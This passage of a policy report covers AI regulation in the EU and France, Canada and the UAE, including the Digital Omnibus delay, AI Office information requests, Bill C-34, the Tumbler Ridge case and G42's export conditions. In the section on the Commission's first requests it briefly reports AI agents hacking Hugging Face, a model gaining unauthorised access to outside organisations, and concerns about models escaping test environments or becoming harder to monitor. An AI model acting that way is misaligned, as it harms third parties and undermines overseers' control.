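The French government's request was narrower. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, it joined Germany in calling for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. Two months earlier, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, had opposed delaying the Act, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. But on 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay.

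Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026. Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the member states adopted it on 29 June (Shumaker, *EU AI Act*, 2026). High-risk systems such as recruitment tools now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. France got a longer delay than it had asked for in Berlin.

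The deal did not change the core duties for frontier models or their dates. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) noted in May that enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models would still start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission began enforcing them on that day. Other changes made the law stricter. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The package also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office supervises many products that developers build on their own models, so a chatbot that Mistral builds on a Mistral model would usually fall under the AI Office rather than a French authority.

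The Omnibus mainly helped companies that make or use AI for sensitive decisions, not frontier developers. The delay it introduced hurt job applicants, borrowers and others whom those systems assess, because they will have to wait longer for protection that the EU had already put into law.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler represents AI companies in dealings with the office and had found it very cooperative until then. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the office had approached dozens of companies by 1 September.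 The subjects included copyright, safety and cybersecurity.

The requests became more urgent that summer after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

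On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But in November it was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

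Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the view that this exemption puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. If an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory, its developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply to it.

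The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers to address systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is plainly operating in real-world conditions. But the exemption is worded broadly, and a court may eventually have to decide what it covers. If the developers win, the Act will do little about models that a company uses only internally, including any it uses to build their successors.

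Staffing may be a more immediate limit. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's institute has more than twice as many specialists, though it cannot compel anyone. The Commission can bring in outside experts. Rules in force since 10 August set out how it selects them and how providers must give access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

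In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to go further. They argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check their claims about compute and test results. Critics saw the same weakness in the 2023 proposal for self-regulation. The Commission now has the legal power to check for itself, but it may not find enough people to do so.

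### INESIA, a French institute without a regulator's powers

On 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, France launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). It brings together researchers and engineers from four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms. In a plan, the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) called INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain had opened its institute more than a year earlier.

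INESIA studies advanced AI, develops tests and supports the people who apply the EU's rules. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release, so its influence on a frontier developer depends on the developer's cooperation or on the Commission's powers.

The government created no new legal entity for INESIA, so its work depends largely on its members' staff and budgets. Inria has started a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). This funding is separate from INESIA's budget and far less than the British institute started with.

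On 7 December 2026, INESIA presented work on cyberattacks, AI agents, knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and how models respond to narratives in public debate. That day, three of its members also published a technical report on cyberattacks. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* sets out INESIA's plans for 2027, which are to improve evaluation methods, build French expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and work more closely with foreign institutes.

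These plans suit a country that has few frontier models but strong mathematicians and security specialists. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described the event as part of an attempt to gain influence in AI safety while France remains far behind the United States and China in building models. A month earlier, Macron's office, the Élysée, had published *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a declaration on a shared responsibility to develop advanced AI safely. France had emphasized security much less in February 2025.

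The government's supervision of INESIA reflects both of its aims. One supervisor is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. The other is the Directorate General for Enterprise, which supports French industry. The directorate's head, Thomas Courbe, argued in *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains* for digital sovereignty and for favouring European suppliers (Courbe, 2026). If INESIA found a serious danger in a Mistral model, one of its two supervisors would have an interest in the company's success. The Commission is less exposed to that conflict of interest, which is a good reason to leave enforcement in Brussels.

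### A European alternative or a favour to Mistral

One argument for lighter rules is that the same duty takes a larger share of a small company's money, because a developer needs lawyers, evaluators and secure systems whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If that cost drives European developers out, Europe will depend even more on American models, and the EU will have fewer engineers who understand the technology it regulates.

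This worry became real in June 2026, when an American order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 16 June, four days after the order, the French government set out a plan for sovereign AI in the civil service. According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), the government barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and told them to use a French model. It could hardly have done so without a capable French developer.

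The voluntary code proposed in 2023 was a strange way to protect a European company like Mistral, because it would also have applied to OpenAI and Google. The American companies had more powerful models, so they stood to escape the heavier duties, and Mistral would have gained no advantage over them. The threshold in the final Act did more for small developers because it placed the heaviest duties on the developers of the largest models.

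Mistral's later conduct also weakened the case for lighter rules. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence were angry. The investment was small and did not give Microsoft control, but the partnership showed that a European developer could depend on American cloud services and customers. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML became a far larger investor in 2025.

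It is a slight exaggeration to say that France served only Mistral. Germany had Aleph Alpha, Italy joined without a developer of similar importance, and an exemption for open models helps universities and start-ups across Europe. Still, it is hard to find another company in French policy that had as much to gain. Mistral has since signed the code that implements the duties it opposed, and it is still in business. Compliance may have been expensive, but Mistral's survival is evidence against the warning that binding rules would put the company out of business.

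On balance, the argument for a European alternative is a good reason to buy from Mistral but not to excuse it from safety tests, because a French model that can help someone attack a hospital is as dangerous as an American one. The EU has begun to help its developers in other ways. In October 2025 Virkkunen announced competitions to develop frontier models, and on 2 December 2026 the Élysée presented a public-private programme for sovereign AI research in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The next day Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026) reported Macron's call for Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China.

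According to an official report published by Vie publique, the French state put €1.1 billion into its AI strategy between 2023 and 2025, but started that phase without a prior evaluation and then considerably changed the priorities, budget and timetable. In June 2026 the prime minister promised another €655 million. According to *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026), the money was not clearly identifiable in the draft 2027 budget that the government presented in October.

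## Canada: a failed AI bill and a turn towards adoption

Canada introduced a general AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before South Korea passed its law. The bill never reached a final vote, and Mark Carney's government has not revived it, concentrating instead on getting Canadians to use more AI and on building computing power at home. A mass shooting in February 2026 renewed demands for legal duties, and a bill now in Parliament would impose some on companies that run chatbots. As of early December 2026, Canada had no law in force for frontier models.

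### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented AIDA as a first step towards rules that would make AI safe while guiding innovation "in a positive direction".

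Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" systems, a term the government had not defined when it tabled the bill, as the law firm Blakes pointed out. A company would have had to work out whether its system was high-impact and, if so, take and monitor measures to reduce the risks of harm and biased results, keep records and publish a plain description of the system. According to Mondaq, the company would also have had to notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

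The bill defined harm only as physical or psychological injury to individuals, damage to their property, or their economic loss. Under that definition, a system that flooded an election with false stories might not have caused any harm.

A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to C$10 million (about US$7 million) or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison. These offences included using personal data that the company knew had been obtained unlawfully, and recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm.

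The innovation minister would have enforced the Act, with powers to order an audit or stop the use of a dangerous system. The minister could also have published warnings about systems that posed a serious risk of imminent harm (BLG, 2022). A new AI and Data Commissioner would have assisted the minister, but the commissioner would have been an official in the minister's own department, which also promotes the AI industry. South Korea's science ministry has the same conflict of interest.

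### Late rules for general-purpose systems

The original bill regulated systems according to their use, which suited a tool for screening job applicants better than a model with many possible uses. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments in a November 2023 letter to the Commons industry committee. They would have created separate duties for general-purpose systems, listed the uses that counted as high-impact, including hiring, health care, policing and biometric identification, and given the Commissioner a stronger role.

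Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) reproduces the definition of a general-purpose system, which covered any AI system designed to be used in, or adapted to, many fields, including ones its developer had not considered. Before releasing such a system, the developer would have had to assess the harm it could do, take steps to reduce that harm and test whether those steps worked. The developer would also have had to try to make the system's output recognisable as AI-generated.

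The definition had no compute threshold, so a start-up with a small general-purpose model would have been in the same category as OpenAI. But the duties would have applied before release, and neither British law nor Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes pre-release duties on frontier developers today.

### Why the bill died

The bill moved slowly. The House of Commons took ten months to send it to committee, in April 2023, and the full text of the amendments arrived seven months later (Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023)). The committee began its line-by-line review with the privacy part, stalled there, and never reached AIDA. In autumn 2024 a dispute over unrelated documents stopped most business in the House. Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session when he announced his resignation as prime minister in January 2025, and all unfinished government bills lapsed.

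A better bill might have passed in that time. The government introduced AIDA without first holding a public consultation on it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that industry dominated the consultation on Bill C-27, and that leaving out civil society and workers contributed to years of controversy. Opponents could fairly complain that ministers were asking Parliament to approve a framework and trust them to define its most important term later.

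The vagueness gave civil society groups and large technology companies reasons to object. The civil society groups wanted a regulator independent of the minister and a definition of harm that included harm to groups, and some asked the government to withdraw AIDA and start again. The companies told the committee that the high-impact categories would cover low-risk uses and that the duties did not match those in other countries. Champagne's amendments addressed some of these complaints, but they also gave the committee a substantially different bill to study.

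Some business leaders argued that regulation would make Canada less competitive. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, said in 2023 that other countries should regulate while Canada invited people to build there, though he was criticising a voluntary code rather than AIDA. These worries probably strengthened opposition to the bill, but the government had not given up on it when the parliamentary session ended. The worries mattered more later, when a new government had to decide whether to bring the bill back.

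### Solomon's case for adoption

Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Within weeks, Solomon said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation so that the economy could benefit from AI. He also doubted that Canada could do much alone when the United States and China did not want to be constrained. Britain's business secretary later made a similar argument against a testing law. Solomon did not reject all rules, and said he would concentrate on privacy and data protection.

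The economic worry had some basis. In a 2025 Statistics Canada survey, only about 12% of businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous year, although Canadian researchers had helped invent modern AI.

Solomon first promised a national strategy by the end of 2025, but it did not appear until June 2026. According to Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*, critics thought the government's advisory group leaned too much towards industry. Public debate then moved towards safety and social effects while the government was still writing the strategy.

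The strategy, called AI for All, reflects both pressures. It includes more than C$2 billion for AI use and literacy, some of it for measures the government had already announced (Global Government Forum, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). In his foreword, Solomon promises wide adoption by workers and small firms, alliances that give Canadians a choice of AI tools, and a "foundation of trust and safety" (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). In the launch statement, he describes the purpose as "putting artificial intelligence to work for Canadians" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

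In Canada's AI strategy, trust is mainly a means to adoption. The goal of adoption can justify rules on privacy or chatbots, which users notice, but it is a weaker reason to regulate frontier risks. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reported that the strategy gave no further detail on legislation to prevent AI harms. The strategy did allow a new sovereign wealth fund to invest in "national champions".

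### Computing power at home

Canada made its largest commitment to AI hardware in 2024, when Trudeau's government set aside C$2 billion for computing. This included up to C$1 billion for public infrastructure, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help companies pay for computing time. Carney's first budget, in November 2025, allotted C$925.6 million over five years to large public AI facilities, though most of that came from money the government had already put aside.

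In *Q&A* (Nichols, 2026), Solomon argues for Canadian alternatives to foreign digital services. The main candidate is Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses. In December 2024, the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing, and Cohere planned to use a data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. The data centre would be in Canada and the model would be Canadian, but a dispute with Washington could still affect CoreWeave or its supply of chips.

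Solomon said in September 2026 that the government would select a project for a national AI supercomputer that autumn. At the same conference he promised a technology regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). He had sounded much less interested in regulation a year earlier, and events in British Columbia were a large part of the reason for the change.

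### The rules already in place

Canada's only rules written for advanced AI developers are voluntary. In September 2023 the government published a code of conduct for generative AI, which asks companies to assess risks, test their systems against misuse before release and help people recognise AI-generated content. Signatories include Cohere, BlackBerry and the telecoms company Telus. The government meant the code to last until AIDA took effect, but the bill failed and the code remains in place.

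The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, roughly a quarter of what Britain's institute started with. It funds and carries out research and works with institutes abroad, but it cannot require a developer to provide a model or fix one. It can draw on excellent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Canada could save money by sharing Britain's testing expertise.

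Privacy law has more force, but it protects personal information rather than public safety. The federal law for businesses dates from 2000, and the privacy commissioner can investigate a company but generally cannot fine it. In June 2026 the government introduced a long-promised update that would include protections for children's data, according to Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use*.

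Some provinces have gone further. Under Quebec's privacy reform, a business that makes a fully automated decision about someone must be able to explain which personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision. Companies must also assess the privacy effects of new systems that handle personal data, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law*. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen applicants. None of these laws addresses the capabilities of frontier models.

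### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company banned the account but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for contacting the police.

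This changed the debate because a company had noticed a possible danger and no law clearly set out what it should do. Earlier arguments about AIDA had mostly concerned harms that a future system might cause. According to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, federal officials met OpenAI after the shooting, and the company said it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the company's failure to report what it had noticed. It was uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to do so, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026).

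On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the company had chosen not to tell the police. They made eight claims under California law. No court has tested these claims or applied this kind of duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Four days later, the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

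Even finding out what happened has been difficult. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and in October the company challenged the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026)).

A strict duty to report would also have drawbacks. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million Canadian users and the company flags one in 10,000 of them each year for violent messages. The police would receive 1,000 reports a year, nearly all about people who were writing fiction, venting or in distress and would never attack anyone. Some of those people might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have directed them to help. But a high threshold for reporting will miss some real threats, and it is debatable whether a company should set that threshold alone.

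### Bill C-34 and its limits

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill is best known for banning social media accounts for children under 16, but it also has a separate set of duties for chatbots. Under the text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a company that runs a regulated chatbot would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content, such as material that incites violence;
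- interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulates users into emotional dependence;
- submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish most of it.

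The bill does not require a company to report a dangerous user to the police. The Commission must write guidelines on when a company "should" notify them, and the company's safety plan must describe its criteria for doing so, "if any". If C-34 had been law in June 2025, OpenAI could probably have made the same decision without breaking the bill's express rules, provided its chatbot had handled the conversations correctly. The government could add a stronger duty later, because the bill lets it prescribe measures for when a user threatens serious violence.

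The Commission would be able to summon witnesses, send inspectors, demand documents and issue orders that the Federal Court can enforce. The maximum administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a company convicted of disobeying an order could be fined up to C$20 million or 5%. A developer with C$30 billion in revenue could owe C$900 million for a violation, compared with about US$20,000 under South Korea's Act.

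The bill would cover frontier models only when they power chatbots. The government would regulate a chatbot because it has many users or poses a significant risk to people in Canada, not because of the compute behind it. A model that a company uses only internally would fall outside the bill, however capable it is. The bill's definition of harmful content includes offering someone skills for terrorism, but it does not seem to cover helping a criminal gang break into a bank's computers for money. The 2023 amendments to AIDA were poorly defined, but they would have required developers to look for a wider range of dangers before release.

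C-34 also repeats one of AIDA's weaknesses by leaving much to regulations, including how many users a chatbot must have before the law covers it. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises ministers for postponing dozens of important decisions, and reports that one MP defended this by saying that settling them all would take a 1,500-page bill. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). Regulations are easier to update than a statute, so some delegation makes sense for chatbots, but Parliament is again voting on duties before anyone knows exactly who will have them.

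The bill has better prospects than AIDA because the government now has a majority. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the Commons heritage committee. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Much of the argument in the committee has been about the age limit and the definition of hatred.

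### Leadership abroad without a law at home

Three weeks before the shooting, Carney gave a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos that made Canada a leading voice for middle powers. He argued that the old rules-based order had broken down and that great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. He said a middle power that negotiated alone with a great power would do so from weakness. He wanted middle powers to build their own strength and form different coalitions for different problems.

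AI was a small part of the speech. Carney said Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). The American restrictions that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June gave him a much better example of the danger than he had in January. But his remarks on AI were about who controls it, and a country can reduce its dependence on American companies without making any model safer.

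Canada sent its AI minister to the 2026 summit in India to discuss partnerships and agreed to a technology alliance with Germany, but it had no working AI law to show other countries. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives calls this the central contradiction of the middle-power moment. The centre cites a poll in which 85% of Canadians wanted AI to be regulated, so public opposition is not a convincing excuse for the lack of a law.

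The criticism is fair, although a country can contribute without passing a law. Britain has influence without one because its institute can test the newest models. Canada also has no law, and it has less testing capacity, so its diplomacy relies more on Carney's standing and its researchers' reputation. Solomon told reporters on 3 December that the world urgently needed a global AI safety board, an idea he and Carney have both promoted (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). At home, his government had not proposed requiring frontier developers to test their models before release or report serious incidents.

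## The United Arab Emirates: investment first, with security conditions set by the United States

The UAE has no law on frontier models either, but it has openly tied its AI industry to the United States. Chatham House lists four strategies for middle powers, which are aligning with an AI superpower, specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries and hedging. The UAE's approach is the first of these. In return for American chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The most concrete limits on Emirati AI companies therefore come from American export rules and a contract with Microsoft. These limits are mainly meant to keep technology away from China and have little to do with how a model behaves.

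### Principles for companies, duties for ministries

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and its financial free zones write their own commercial and data rules, so an AI company's duties depend partly on where it is based. The federal government launched its AI strategy in 2017 and updated it in 2023, aiming to make the country a global AI leader by 2031. A 2024 charter adds principles such as safety, privacy and human oversight, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. Neither the strategy nor the charter binds companies. *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide for businesses from the law firm CMS, rates the country's regulatory risk as low and lists no dedicated AI law.

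In December 2026 the government announced a binding AI law, but it covers only the use of AI by federal bodies. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that the cabinet's decree-law requires these bodies to classify a system's risks before and during its use, keep it under human oversight, and tell people if AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them. AI may analyse a case and recommend an outcome, but it may not exercise a discretionary power, such as deciding whether someone deserves a permit when the law leaves that decision to an official.

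The decree-law also promotes AI by letting federal bodies use it in their decisions without amendments to the separate laws that govern each body. The government plans to offer all its customers an AI assistant called Mira from March 2027. None of the reported provisions imposes duties on developers.

Other federal laws do bind companies that use AI. The personal data law dates from 2021, but HSF Kramer, another law firm, describes the office meant to enforce it as "yet to be established". A child safety law for digital services, covering matters such as age checks and content moderation, took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives companies until the end of December to comply (Middle East Briefing's *UAE's Child Digital Safety Law*). A company could train a model in Abu Dhabi using far more than 10^26 FLOP without having to tell any Emirati regulator what the model can do.

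### Regulation 10 in Dubai's financial centre

The most detailed AI rules for companies apply in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law. Regulation 10, introduced in late 2023, covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. It distinguishes the deployer, which uses or benefits from the system, from the operator, which runs it on the deployer's behalf.

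Both have to tell users what the system does with their data, what limits humans have set on it, and whether it can define new purposes for itself. They must also keep a register of how they use the system and be able to explain its processing in plain language. For high-risk processing, a company may have to appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose role is similar to a data protection officer's. Taha (2026), in *AI Regulation In The DIFC*, expected the centre's data commissioner to set certification requirements during 2026.

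Noqta, a technology site, reports that full enforcement began on 1 January 2026. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* reports that fines under the centre's data law ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 (Khan and Khan, 2025). Even the largest would matter only to a small firm. The centre has since consulted on amendments that would add safety, including protection from physical harm, to the principles for designing a system. The law firm Hadef & Partners thinks the amendments would refine the regulation without changing who is responsible for what.

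Regulation 10 is a data protection rule, so it applies only when a system processes personal data. A bank's loan assistant processes such data, but an AI agent that searches industrial software for weaknesses might not, even though it could do far more damage.

### State money and Emirati models

The UAE's main AI company is G42, an Abu Dhabi group that runs data centres and cloud services and develops models. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, a state-backed investment firm that G42 helped to found in 2024, has invested in foreign developers, including OpenAI and xAI. A minority stake in a developer gives the investor a share of its profits but doesn't guarantee access to its models.

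The country has also trained models at home. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre belonging to the Abu Dhabi government, develops the Falcon models. Its largest early release, Falcon 180B, had 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

6 × 180 × 10^9 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

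Falcon 180B's training compute was a little over a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and under 4% of South Korea's. The model was one of the largest openly available when it came out in 2023, but did not match the best American models.

Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, develops the K2 models. It has trained some of them from scratch, but it built K2 Think, a reasoning model released with G42 in 2025, on Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By using such models, the UAE could promise to stop buying Chinese hardware and still benefit from Chinese research.

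### Stargate UAE, planned and built

The UAE's biggest AI project is a campus that the UAE and U.S. governments announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, starting with 1 GW. That first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

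Only a small part of the campus has been built so far. On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data centre company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test the equipment before normal use. Those 200 megawatts are a fifth of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE and 4% of that planned for the full campus, and none of them appear to have been in regular operation by then.

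Limited electricity supply could slow construction of the rest of the campus. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials were redesigning the project in response. The first phase would go ahead with better protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

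### What the United States asked for in return for chips

In November 2025 the American government let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) was still urging officials to publish them.

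More is known about the contract between G42 and Microsoft. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with both governments. They have not published the full text, but executives and officials have described parts of it to reporters. Together with the general American export rules, it creates four main conditions:

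- G42 must protect American chips and models against theft;
- it must check who its customers are, mainly to keep out Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips themselves;
- it cannot move the chips to another country without any American permission that export law requires;
- it must remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

The customer checks matter because a company can use a chip without owning it. Suppose a Chinese developer's subsidiary in a third country rents 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi to train a model. The chips never leave the building, so an inspector who counts them would find nothing wrong. To detect this, G42 would have to find out who owns the subsidiary and what it is training.

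Two organisations check compliance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it would monitor G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), and it can refuse future exports. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, which Smith presented as a way to avoid relying on Emirati courts. But Microsoft is G42's investor and business partner, so it would lose money if it exposed a serious breach. The bureau is the more credible monitor because it has less to lose commercially.

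### Easier exports after July 2026

The bureau has since loosened its control. On 10 July 2026 the United States announced that the UAE government and approved companies could get advanced chips without a licence. The companies include G42, its cloud business Core42, and American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States.

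The American government can still decide which companies to approve. But licences let officials review particular sales and attach conditions to them, and they will now have fewer chances to do so. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the main beneficiaries of the change, argued that it would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

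MGX did not get the same freedom, but the Commerce Department promised to review applications involving it favourably. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security. The investment makes it harder to trust that officials set the conditions on security grounds alone, though it does not prove that MGX bought better treatment, since the UAE had also been a useful ally in the war.

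Having the chips also doesn't guarantee access to the models. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. If the United States issued a similar order, the chips in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but Emirati customers could lose the American models running on them.

### Protection against theft and not against the model

These conditions make AI somewhat safer. A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) can remove the model's safeguards and run it anywhere, so guarding the weights well reduces the risk of misuse. Customer checks could also stop some criminals from renting large amounts of computing power.

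The export conditions do much less when the owner and the customers are all legitimate. An approved Emirati company could train a model on properly secured chips, with no Chinese equipment in the building, and find in testing that the model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The company would have diverted nothing and lost nothing, so it could release the model without breaking any of the four conditions. To stop the release, a regulator would need a rule about the model's capabilities and the right to see the test results. The export conditions are a poor substitute for that rule because the American government wrote them to protect its lead over China.

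### G42's own safety framework

G42 has tried to fill the gap voluntarily. In February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, as it had promised when it signed the commitments at the Seoul AI summit. METR and SaferAI, two organisations that specialise in AI risk, helped with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve companies, including G42, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

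The framework sets capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. G42's summary names two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. G42 evaluates its models throughout their life and promises to add safeguards, change a model's behavior or limit its deployment if the model approaches a threshold.

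G42 has four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft. A low-risk model gets basic safeguards, and G42 may release it openly. At the second level against misuse, the company filters prompts and monitors use in real time. At the third, it has testers attack the model and releases it in stages. Protection against theft rises from access controls to encryption and requiring several people to approve access. The summary describes the highest level of each only as "maximum" protection, so outsiders can check little about it.

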